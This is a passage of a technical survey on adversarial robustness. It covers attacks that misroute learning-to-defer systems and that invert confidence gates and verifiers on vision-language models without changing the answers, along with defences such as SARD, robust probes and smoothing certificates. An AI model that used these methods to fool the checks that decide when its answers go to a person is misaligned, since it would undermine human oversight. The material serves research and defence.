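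A router usually chooses between two models by cost. Learning to defer is a more general method that divides inputs among a model and several experts, who may be people or other programs. In the two-stage version, the model and experts are fixed, and training produces only the allocation rule, called the rejector. For each input x, the rejector computes a score r(x, j) for each agent j, meaning the model or an expert, and gives the input to the agent with the highest score.

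Each agent has a cost cⱼ for the input. In classification this is 0 if the agent is right and 1 if it is wrong, plus any fee for consulting it. Choosing an agent is a yes-or-no decision without a useful gradient, so training minimises a smooth substitute:

Σⱼ τⱼ · Φ(r, x, j), where τⱼ = Σ cᵢ over all agents i other than j

In the simplest case, Φ(r, x, j) is −ln of agent j's share after a softmax over the scores. Suppose the model is right and two experts are wrong, so the costs are 0, 1 and 1. The weights τ are then 2, 1 and 1. The loss is smallest when the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the model gets the input.

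Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, turn this loss into two attacks. Both look for an altered input x′ within the perturbation budget:

untargeted: maximise Σⱼ τⱼ · Φ(r, x′, j)

targeted at agent t: minimise τₜ · Φ(r, x′, t)

The untargeted attack pushes the input towards agents with high costs, so the attacker has to know which agents are wrong. The targeted attack only has to raise one agent's score above the others. The term τₜ in its objective doesn't depend on the perturbed input x′, so the attacker can drop it and needs no labels. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who earns a fee for each case and colludes with someone who can steer cases to that specialist.

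The analysis assumes that the perturbation affects the rejector but not the agents' predictions, so any damage comes from misallocation. A real attacker who alters an image before it enters the system could fool both the rejector and some of the agents.

### Robust training for the allocation rule

Montreuil and colleagues' defence, SARD, replaces Φ with

Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν · max over x′ of ‖Δⱼ(x′) − Δⱼ(x)‖

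Here Δⱼ(x) lists agent j's lead over each of the other agents, and ρ and ν are constants chosen by cross-validation. The second term penalises how far an attacker can move those leads within the budget. If an agent leads by 2 and 3 points and the attacker can reduce these leads to 0.5 and 1, they move by √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. Training averages the weighted losses over all examples and adds an ordinary regularisation term. An allocation can't change if the leads move by less than the smallest lead, but SARD does not certify that this condition holds for new inputs.

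The paper proves a consistency guarantee instead. Let ε₀ be how far the main model's expected cost is above the best achievable, and ε₁ the same for the rejector's training loss under attack. The expected cost of the whole system under attack is then at most

ε₀ + C · ε₁

above its best achievable value, where C is a constant that depends on the loss. The proof makes two assumptions about the available rejectors. They must treat the agents symmetrically, and for any input there must be one that keeps the agents' scores at least ρ apart, in the same order, throughout the budget. The short form of the bound also ignores terms that vanish only if the rejector and the model can be any function at all.

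Such a result means that minimising the training loss also moves the cost towards its lowest achievable value, though that value may still be high. The guarantee is weaker for SARD than for the original loss in the proof, which is harder to optimise. SARD's loss is an upper bound on the original loss, and the theorem is stated in terms of the gap between SARD's loss and the original loss's minimum, which may stay above zero however well training goes.

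Montreuil and colleagues compared SARD with earlier methods on three tasks: classifying CIFAR-100 images, predicting house prices in California, and detecting objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. For CIFAR-100, they simulated three experts, each right 94% of the time on its assigned classes, and gave expert 3 only a few classes.

| Task and measure | Method | No attack | Untargeted | To expert 1 | To expert 2 | To expert 3 |
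|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | Earlier | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| Housing, error (lower is better) | Earlier | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Housing, error (lower is better) | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Object detection, mean precision | Earlier | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 20.4 | – |
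| Object detection, mean precision | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 39.5 | – |

SARD lost almost six points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images and very little on the other tasks, but it was far more robust to every attack.

The table also gives a reason to doubt the untargeted attack. This attack may send an input to any agent, so a perfect version would do at least as much damage as any targeted attack. But it left the earlier CIFAR-100 method with 17.2% accuracy, while steering every input to expert 3 left 13.4%. On housing, it raised the error to 0.29, while the best targeted attack raised it to 0.41. The untargeted search therefore missed damaging perturbations, and SARD's 49.8% may also be too high. A stronger test would run the targeted attack towards every agent for each input and keep the most damaging result, as Tramèr and colleagues did with classes when they attacked detectors.

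### Weighting sensors by their estimated reliability

A driving system that combines a camera with lidar (laser ranging) or radar can give each sensor a weight instead of picking one, and reduce that weight when the sensor seems unreliable. Two papers from 2026 propose or recommend this, but neither tested an attack on the reliability estimate itself.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, estimate uncertainty at each location by the distance between the sensor's features and the closest features stored from training. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then refines this map using the whole scene. The system suppresses the most uncertain regions and summarises each sensor's uncertainty as a number Qₘ between 0 and 1. The sensor's weight is proportional to

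exp(−Qₘ) + 0.5 · V

where V is the variance of the uncertainties across the sensors. Suppose blur gives the camera an uncertainty of 0.9 while lidar and radar are at 0.2. The camera's weight is then 0.21. An attacker who could keep the blur but lower the camera's uncertainty to 0.1 would raise its weight to 0.36, making it the most trusted sensor.

The formula also limits such an attack, because with three sensors each weight always stays between about 0.18 and 0.54. The lower limit has a drawback, because even a sensor with the highest possible uncertainty keeps at least about 18% of the weight, although the system may already have suppressed much of its signal.

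Wang and colleagues tested CRUISE with simulated motion blur, bad exposure and lidar noise. On one driving data set, CRUISE had an average precision of 65.9%, compared with 64.0% for the best alternative uncertainty method. None of these disturbances is designed to keep the estimated uncertainty low. An attacker with the weights could try to move the camera's features close to stored ones while still causing a detection error, much as logit matching caused a detector to classify manipulated images as natural. Wang and colleagues leave unreliable guidance from the vision-language model to future work.

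Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well five existing systems perform when one sensor fails. They used disturbances that require no knowledge of the network, such as blur, a lens in front of the camera and false radar points. The weakest setting of vertical motion blur lowered the precision of the two object detectors by 14% and 20%, and made one depth estimator's average error 3.5 times as large. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' precision by only about 3%.

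Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems rely mostly on the camera, filter radar points and give less weight to doubtful ones. But the radar disturbances did not target the confidence weights, so the small losses don't show that those weights would survive a direct attack. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating the camera with the same suspicion as the radar. They propose their reliability-weighted design as a research direction and did not evaluate it.

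They do recognise that an attacked sensor can be wrong and still very confident, so they suggest also checking whether the sensors agree. For a camera depth estimate d_c and a radar estimate d_r, with uncertainties σ_c and σ_r, one possible measure of disagreement is

|d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the camera puts a car at 20 metres and the radar at 30, each with an uncertainty of 1 metre, the disagreement is 5. An attacker who controls only the camera image can't change the radar reading, but raising the camera's uncertainty to 9 metres would lower the disagreement to 1. This would also reduce the camera's weight, so the attacker would have to trade a hidden conflict against less influence on the result.

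## Confidence gates on vision-language models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked the confidence scores of models that answer questions about pictures. These models are often used with a confidence gate, a selection rule that accepts the answer or defers to a person. The attack had to leave every character of the written answer unchanged, whereas ACE and the calibration attacks preserved a classifier's label.

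### Seven scores on four models

The four models were InternVL3.5 (2 billion parameters), Molmo2 (4 billion), LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). The questions came from GQA and VQAv2, which have open questions about photographs, and POPE, which has yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Each model was tested on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, half of which it had answered correctly. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched a person's on 99% of a sample of 300.

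They attacked seven confidence scores. Most of these read the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally at each token.

- Token probability summarises the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.
- P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a small network that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.
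- SAPLMA is a similar network that reads the hidden state at the end of the answer.
- CCPS measures how stable the answer's hidden states are under small internal disturbances.
- CCPS-D is a version of CCPS with a usable gradient.
- FULL combines the individual scores.
- COUPLED reads only eight directions in the hidden state, chosen because they determine which answer token beats its closest competitors.

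The small networks learned from 20,000 GQA questions, so VQAv2 and POPE were unfamiliar to them. The attack on each picture worked as follows:

1. As in ACE, choose to lower the score of a right answer or raise that of a wrong one.
2. Take 15 PGD steps of 2/255 along the gradient of the score, keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original.
3. Among the pictures produced on the way, consider only those for which every answer token still leads its closest competitor by at least 1 in the logits. Keep the one that moves the score furthest.
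4. Save it as an ordinary 8-bit image, have the model write its answer again, and compare the two answers byte by byte.

In the fourth step, the researchers excluded 41 of the 12,000 answers because they had changed. A question kept its original score if no picture both preserved the answer and moved the score in the harmful direction. Saving the pictures also shows that the attack survives rounding, which the smallest ACE perturbations would not have survived.

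### Wrong answers ranked first

The table gives the median AUROC over the seven scores. The last column covers only P(IK) and SAPLMA, for an attacker who doesn't know which answers are right.

| Model | Benchmark | No attack | Attacker knows the right answers | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | GQA | 0.797 | 0.016 | 0.291 |
| InternVL | VQAv2 | 0.724 | 0.015 | 0.391 |
| InternVL | POPE | 0.779 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
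| Molmo | GQA | 0.780 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
| Molmo | VQAv2 | 0.787 | 0.039 | 0.367 |
| Molmo | POPE | 0.795 | 0.000 | 0.287 |
| LLaVA | GQA | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.327 |
| LLaVA | VQAv2 | 0.758 | 0.020 | 0.354 |
| LLaVA | POPE | 0.745 | 0.000 | 0.304 |
| Gemma | GQA | 0.745 | 0.060 | 0.432 |
| Gemma | VQAv2 | 0.774 | 0.086 | 0.435 |
| Gemma | POPE | 0.733 | 0.008 | 0.362 |

The informed attacker pushed AUROC below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of seven scores and twelve model-benchmark pairings. For every score except COUPLED, AUROC fell to 0.102 or lower on all twelve pairings. An AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every wrong answer scored higher than every right one.

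An attacker who knows the right answers is a worst case, and ACE's main limitation was that it needed this knowledge. The label-free attacker in the last column uses the model's own score on the original picture to guess whether the answer is right. It lowers high scores, assuming those answers are right, and raises low scores, assuming those answers are wrong. Across the 24 tests, AUROCs under this attack were between 0.26 and 0.46.

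A rough calculation shows that the attack can defeat the gate even when the attacker often misjudges which answers are right. Suppose the attacker judges 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones correctly, and the attack raises the scores of answers judged wrong above the scores of all those judged right. In a pair of one right and one wrong answer, both judgements are correct 49% of the time, which ranks the wrong answer higher, and both are mistaken 9% of the time, which ranks the right answer higher. In the other 42% of pairs, the attack moves both scores in the same direction. If half of those pairs stay in the correct order, the AUROC is 0.30. A more accurate confidence score improves this attacker's guesses.

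Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested the label-free attack on only two scores because only those had separate data for deciding what counts as a high score. They don't consider this a limit of the attack, but it remains untested on the other five scores.

Keeping the answer the same fixes only the most probable token at each position, and the attack still changed the probabilities of the other tokens. The researchers therefore repeated it with a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With a limit of 0.2 nats at every answer token, SAPLMA's AUROC stayed below 0.5 on all twelve pairings, and the average fall was 62% of the original. With a limit of 0.05 nats, it was 36%. Gemma's AUROC was still between 0.16 and 0.30, but the other three models recovered to between 0.49 and 0.70. For those three, much of the attack's effect came from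 changing the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't write. Gemma is unusual because its output probabilities are very sensitive to the picture. Changing pixels by a single brightness level moves them by about 0.11 nats.

### Pairs with the same answer

The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. In some of these pairs the two answers have the same text, such as "yes" to one question where it is correct and "yes" to another where it isn't. Khanmohammadi and colleagues separate these pairs from the rest:

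AUROC = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs with identical answers. A_same is the AUROC within those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC within pairs whose answers differ. An invented example with four answers shows the calculation:

| Answer | Correct? | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No | Right | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Yes | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.5 |
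| No | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Before the attack, both right answers rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. After the attack, the ranking from highest to lowest is wrong "no", right "yes", wrong "yes", right "no". When the two answers in a pair are the same, the right one ranks higher for "yes" but lower for "no", so A_same is 0.5. When they differ, the right one always ranks lower, so A_cross is 0. Half of the pairs share an answer, so the AUROC is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.25.

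Comparing identical answers separately from different ones is useful because an answer's text can itself be evidence of whether it is correct. If a model is usually right when it answers "no", a confidence score can do fairly well just by ranking "no" above other answers, and an attack that can't change the answer can't remove that evidence. The text can't distinguish between two identical answers, so the score has to depend on other information, which the attacker may be able to change.

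Whether the attacker succeeds on a pair depends on each score's reachable range, the interval of values it can take within the budget while the answer stays the same. Suppose a correct "yes" can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95 and a wrong "yes" anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The ranges overlap, so the attacker can set the correct answer's score to 0.5 and the wrong answer's to 0.6. If a share ρ of the same-answer pairs overlap in this way, an attacker who reaches the ends of the ranges can keep A_same at or below 1 − ρ.

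The one combination that stayed above 0.5 was COUPLED on Molmo with POPE:

0.525 · 0.567 + 0.475 · 0.467 = 0.520

Only 36% of its same-answer pairs overlapped. For InternVL on POPE, about as many pairs shared an answer, but 99.8% of them overlapped, and COUPLED's AUROC fell to 0.002. Overlap was also low for Molmo on GQA and VQAv2, at 44% and 38%. But few pairs shared an answer, so the same-answer pairs had little effect on the AUROC, which fell to 0.29 and 0.25.

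This exception is weak because the 95% interval around 0.520 runs from 0.483 to 0.557, and COUPLED's AUROC on Molmo with POPE was only 0.671 before the attack. Its resistance may also come partly from a constraint on the attack. COUPLED depends on the directions that determine which token ranks first, and the attack has to keep the same token first, so it can't move far along those directions. An attacker willing to change the answer would not have that restriction. The formula only regroups the pairs and can't be used to predict which score will withstand an attack.

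### Worse than no gate

To measure the harm, Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a gate on the FULL score. They set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images and kept that threshold during the attack. Their first test reused images they had made to mislead token probability, not the gate. On InternVL with POPE, these images switched 84.8% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted. An attack aimed directly at the gate's score raised this to 89.4%.

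Half of the answers in these tests are wrong, far above the models' normal error rates, so the researchers also reweighted the results to match each model's normal rate. The table gives the accuracy of accepted answers on POPE after this reweighting.

| Model | No gate | Gate, no attack | Gate, reused attack | Gate, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
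| Molmo | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA | 87.8% | 96.4% | 72.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma | 85.5% | 96.9% | 90.9% | 43.7% |

Accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using the gate in eight of the twelve pairings under the reused attack and in all twelve under the direct attack. This comparison assumes that the attacker alters every picture. If the attacker alters only a few, the gate may still help overall while failing on those pictures.

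An operator monitoring the share of answers the gate accepts might not notice the reused attack. For InternVL on POPE, the published figures imply that the gate accepted about 29% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones before the attack, or 27% of all answers at the usual error rate. Under the attack, it accepted roughly 20% of right answers and about 90% of wrong ones. Because wrong answers are rare, the overall share was still between 26% and 29%. The direct attack would be easier to spot, because the same calculation gives an overall share of 16% to 18%.

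Changing the threshold doesn't repair the gate. Its average AURC, which covers all thresholds, rose from 0.288 to 0.823. The formula given earlier puts the worst possible AURC at about 0.847 for a set with half its answers wrong, and InternVL on POPE reached 0.846.

### Training a probe to ignore the attack

The researchers then tried to train a sturdier score. They kept the vision-language model fixed and trained new small networks, or probes, on its hidden states. The training loss was

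classification loss + β · (largest change in the probe's output under attack)

For each training example, the second term takes the largest change in the probe's output caused by any image in a pool of images altered without changing the answer. It then averages these changes over the examples. The pool was regenerated during training so that the attacks kept up with the probe. A larger weight β penalises changes in the probe's output more heavily.

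Two success criteria were set before training. On unaltered images, the probe had to beat a score based only on how often each answer text is correct. Under attack, its AUROC had to exceed 0.55. No probe met both criteria on any of the twelve pairings. The table shows three of the pairings, with the AUROC before and after the attack.

| β | Gemma, POPE | Gemma, VQAv2 | LLaVA, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
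| 0.3 | 0.865 → 0.061 | 0.706 → 0.238 | 0.818 → 0.290 |
| 1 | 0.862 → 0.059 | 0.724 → 0.359 | 0.828 → 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.829 → 0.103 | 0.713 → 0.540 | 0.827 → 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.629 → 0.385 | 0.670 → 0.537 | 0.768 → 0.544 |

The trade-off is clearest for Gemma on POPE, where the probe became harder for the attack to shift only when it also became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. LLaVA on POPE came closest to success, with its probe averaging 0.755 before the attack and 0.536 after it over three training runs at β = 10.

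The strict pass mark does not capture a partial benefit. A gate with an AUROC near 0.54 under attack is almost useless, but one with an AUROC of 0.06 is worse because it favours wrong answers. On Gemma with VQAv2, β = 3 avoided this reversal and performed no worse than β = 0.3 on clean pictures.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain that a probe can't change the hidden states it reads. It can only ignore the directions that the attack moves, and those directions also carry information about correctness. Adversarial training of the whole model could change the hidden states, as it does in the image classifiers discussed earlier, but the researchers did not try it. To save computation, they trained eleven of the twelve sets of probes against a weaker attack than the one used for testing. The remaining set, for LLaVA on VQAv2, was trained against the full-strength attack and still reached only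 0.517 under attack, so the weaker training does not explain all the failures.

### A second model as the judge

Another remedy is to give the picture, question and answer to a separately trained model and ask whether the answer is correct. The attacker knows the first model's weights but may know little about this verifier. The experiment covered twelve pairs, with each of the four models serving as the verifier in three. The table shows the verifier's average AUROC as the attacker gains more access to the verifier.

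| Attacker's access to the verifier | All 12 pairs | 9 pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None, only pictures made against the first model | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Its yes-or-no decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Its scores, with 600 queries | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Its weights and gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The attack had no access to the verifier and lowered its AUROC only from 0.655 to 0.571, whereas the first model's own score had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same pictures. But the verifier was already weak before the attack, since the scores inside the answering models had median AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.571 is too close to chance to be of much use to a gate.

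The decision-only attack appears weaker than the no-access attack, but an attacker who sees the verifier's decisions can always do at least as well as one with no access by reusing the pictures made against the first model. The two attacks used different searches. The no-access attack used the right answers to choose the most damaging of several ready-made pictures, while the decision-only attack had to find each change in the verifier's verdict by trial and error. The differences are also within the statistical uncertainty.

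An attacker who can see the scores can estimate a gradient by making small random changes to the image and observing how the score changes. This brought the average AUROC below chance. Attacks using real gradients lowered it much further. In one pair, where InternVL judged Molmo's answers, the AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.063.

The average of 0.287 understates the gradient attack's strength. When Molmo was the verifier, the attack relied on a differentiable copy of its image preprocessing that did not exactly match the original, so the gradients were slightly wrong. In one such pair, the AUROC fell only from 0.754 to 0.744. The last column covers the nine pairs without this problem.

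Answers were hardest to attack through queries when the verifier was very sure about them. In the strongest pair, the answers whose verdict the attack could not change started an average of 0.335 from the decision threshold, compared with 0.047 for the others. A better verifier may therefore slow an attacker who can only send queries, but the tests give no reason to expect it to stop one who has the weights.

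### Cleaning the picture, adding noise and longer answers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested five simple ways of cleaning the image against an attacker who didn't know about them. Strong JPEG compression worked best, but it still left the attacker 38% to 76% of P(IK)'s reachable range and changed between 3% and 36% of the model's own answers. In the tests on image-quality metrics, several simple defences of this kind did much worse once the attacker took them into account.

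The researchers ran an informed attack on randomised smoothing, which averages the SAPLMA score over noisy copies of the picture. For LLaVA on GQA, with the stronger of two noise levels, the smoothed score had an AUROC of 0.784 on pictures made to attack the unsmoothed score. The informed attack, which used expectation over transformation with eight noisy copies at each step, lowered the AUROC to 0.200. The researchers tried this attack on LLaVA and InternVL but not on the other two models.

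The attack needs a new optimisation for every picture. A single pattern applied to all pictures did no better than random noise, although such universal patterns did raise several image-quality scores. By one perceptual measure, the change at 8/255 is about as noticeable as cropping two pixels and resizing, and a careful viewer can see it in a minority of pictures.

Most answers in the main tests were a few words long. Prompting three of the models to explain their reasoning produced longer answers, with median lengths of 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo writes longer answers without this prompt. Almost no two long answers are identical, so w is close to zero and only A_cross matters.

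| Model | P(IK) | SAPLMA | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 | 0.515 → 0.082 |
| LLaVA | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 | 0.552 → 0.351 |
| Molmo | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 | 0.540 → 0.184 |
| Gemma | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 | 0.627 → 0.331 |

The trained scores stayed above 0.5 on InternVL and LLaVA but not on Molmo and Gemma. Token probability fell on all four, although it had been close to useless on three of them before the attack. Model size, answer length and the strength of the original signal don't explain the difference, and the researchers offer no other explanation.

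The results for InternVL and LLaVA may partly reflect how hard the search was. Only about 3% of the attack's steps left the whole answer unchanged, so the attack had few images to choose from. This rate was the same for all four models, so it can't alone explain why two resisted the attack and two didn't. A search designed for long answers might still lower the results for all four.

### Confidence stated in words

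A user who can't see a model's internal numbers can ask it how sure it is. For Gemma on GQA, this stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554 before any attack, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues left it out of their main results.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested text models separately, asking them to answer medical, legal and general questions and give their confidence as a percentage. The attacker sees only the model's text and looks for small edits to the question that lower this percentage. One method deletes each word in turn to find the words that affect confidence most, then replaces those words with synonyms. Other methods add typos or randomly swap, remove and replace words. The table gives averages for models that were about one to three years old at the time.

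| Models | Edits | Average drop, all questions | Questions with a drop | Average drop on those | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 points | 29% | 18.5 points | 22% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Random word edits | 7.6 points | 43% | 17.6 points | 42% | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B | Random word edits | 4.7 points | 33% | 13.2 points | 27% | 62% |
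| GPT-4o | Random word edits | 4.8 points | 38% | 11.1 points | 13% | 33% |

These attacks are much weaker than the ones on images, and harder to interpret. Many edits changed the answer as well as the confidence. If an edit turns a right answer into a wrong one and the stated confidence falls from 90% to 70%, a gate that now rejects the answer is working properly. Obadinma and Zhu also measured average confidence, not how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so their results can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.05. They only tried to lower confidence, and note that raising it is possible but would have less effect because the models were already very confident.

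Stated confidence also changed little when words were removed from the question, which makes it difficult to attack but means it gives a user little information. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted the most important words of a question one after another, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone.

Another attack adds a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to lower confidence on many questions at once. An evolutionary search produced the string, starting from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. The attack lowered average confidence by 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B but only 1.6 on GPT-3.5, and the largest drop in any one setting was 29.5 points. Random words from the same list had almost no effect on average. A more natural-sounding version of the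 attack worked better on GPT-3.5, with an average drop of 6.7 points. Paraphrasing the prompt gave little protection and often changed the stated confidence when there was no attack. A perplexity filter missed most of the altered prompts.

An attacker can also use a model's stated judgements as a guide. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) repeatedly asks the model to compare variants of an input and uses its answers in place of the gradient, which is unavailable in a black-box attack.

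 *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* also notes that stated confidence depends on how the prompt frames the request.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling a model to answer confidently and without hesitation affects how well uncertainty methods separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested 19 methods, including stated confidence, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The instruction made many of the methods worse, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini, while typos and earlier conversation mostly did little harm.

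Stated confidence was also hard to use with a fixed threshold, even without an attacker. Bakman and colleagues used one set of trivia questions to choose thresholds that would catch a given share of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers, then tested those thresholds on other questions from the same collection. The share caught missed the target by an average of 17 percentage points with stated confidence, compared with less than 5 points for most other methods.

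Methods that sample several answers and compare them resisted the confident instruction better than the other methods. This offers some evidence about the multi-pass estimators that Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack, but a general instruction is a much weaker test than a gradient attack. An attacker with the weights could optimise an image over many sampled answers at once, much as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout, but none of these studies tried this.

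## Why a separate score can be moved, and what can be guaranteed

The attacked systems differ widely, but a linear model with two inputs explains most of the attacks. It also shows when an added score makes an attack harder.

### A label and a score in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier computes the margin w · x and chooses class A if it is positive and class B otherwise. A separate head computes the score v · x, and the selection rule accepts the answer if the score is at least 0.5. Take

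w = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8), x = (1, −0.5)

The margin is 1, so the label is A. The score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the rule rejects the answer. An attacker who adds (0, 0.5) turns the input into (1, 0). The score rises to 0.6, and the rule accepts the answer. The margin is still 1 because it doesn't depend on the input's second coordinate.

The same attack works whenever w and v point along different lines. The part of v that has no effect on the margin is

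v⊥ = v − (v · w / w · w) w

and a change δ along v⊥ shifts the score by ‖v⊥‖ · ‖δ‖. Here v⊥ is (0, 0.8), so raising the score by 0.3 takes a change of 0.375. The MADC attack on image-quality metrics used the same kind of projection to avoid changing the distance from the original picture.

The attacker doesn't have to keep the margin constant, because the label depends only on its sign. The score rises fastest along v. Adding (0.18, 0.24), a change of only 0.3, reaches the threshold and raises the margin to 1.18.

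A score that equals the margin can therefore be attacked too. With v = w, an attacker who adds (−0.9, 0) lowers both the score and the margin from 1 to 0.1. The rule then rejects the answer, although the label is still A. If an input from class B has a margin of 0.2, adding (0.4, 0) makes the rule accept the wrong answer, A. The top softmax probability of a two-class model can be attacked in the same way because it depends only on the size of the margin.

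If the attacker has an unlimited budget, only a score that depends on the label alone can resist every such attack. Such a score could reflect that the classifier is right more often when it answers A than when it answers B, but it could not distinguish a correct A from an incorrect one.

In a real network, the gradients of the margin and the score replace w and v. They change as the input moves, so an attack such as PGD recomputes them at every step. If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, lowering the score soon brings the input to the class boundary, as may have happened with the COUPLED score.

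### Many small changes add up

If no input value can change by more than ε, the largest possible shift in a linear score is

ε · (|v₁| + … + |v_d|)

The attacker raises the score the most by moving every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 values. With weights of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each value contributes about 0.0003, but together they shift the score by about 0.96, almost the full range of a score between 0 and 1.

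Random noise moves the score much less than an attack of the same size because most of the noise's effects cancel. If every input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, which is 55 times less than under the attack. A score can therefore be stable under noise and still be easy to attack.

Having to keep the label the same may barely limit how far the attacker can shift the score. Suppose the margin's weights also have a size of 0.01, but their signs match those of the score's weights for only half of the inputs. The attacker can then shift the score by the full 0.96 without changing the margin. If the signs match for three quarters of the inputs, the attacker can still shift the score by 0.48 without changing the margin.

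Larger pictures can make this worse. If the weight vector always has length 1 and all its entries are the same size, the largest shift is ε√d, which is 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. The shift grows because the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately. If the limit were instead a fixed straight-line distance r for the whole picture, the shift could not exceed r at any picture size.

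### When an added score helps

An attacker who must change the label and pass the score check has fewer usable perturbations than one who must only change the label. In the two-input example, reaching the class boundary takes a change of 1. There the score is −0.4, so the attacker must also raise the second input by 1.125 to get the new label accepted. The total distance is √(1² + 1.125²), or about 1.51. For any budget between 1 and 1.51, the score check stops an attack that would have succeeded against the classifier alone.

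If the score were ten times as sensitive to the second input, with the same starting value and threshold, that input would have to change by only 0.11. The total distance would fall to 1.006, so the score would add almost no protection. An added score helps against a joint attack only to the extent that the score is hard to move. Carlini and Wagner's results are consistent with this: the detectors that were neural networks increased the required distortion by only 10% to 34%.

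Rejection can also enlarge a guarantee that holds against every attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the general form of the smoothing certificate that Kopetzki and colleagues used. If the most common answer under noise of standard deviation σ has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

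can put the runner-up ahead. With σ = 0.5, a right label at 70% and a wrong one at 30%, R is 0.262. Suppose the classifier may also answer "uncertain", and this leaves 62% right, 18% wrong and 20% uncertain. The wrong label now cannot overtake the right one within 0.305, an increase of 16%.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) derives two certificates for classifiers that reject uncertain inputs. The first gives the distance within which the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low, so it also covers attempts to force a rejection. The second gives the distance within which the classifier either keeps its label or reports high uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the second distance was up to 20.93% larger than the certified distance without rejection, which is a modest gain even at its largest.

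### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved a limit on how much rejection can help. In his definition, a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects. For an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
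2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. The search in the second step always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The detector accepts only correct labels at that distance, so the label of x′ is right.

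Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The constructed classifier is too slow for practical use because the search in the second step is a hard optimisation problem, but it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that data currently seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. So if a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known, those results are probably wrong.

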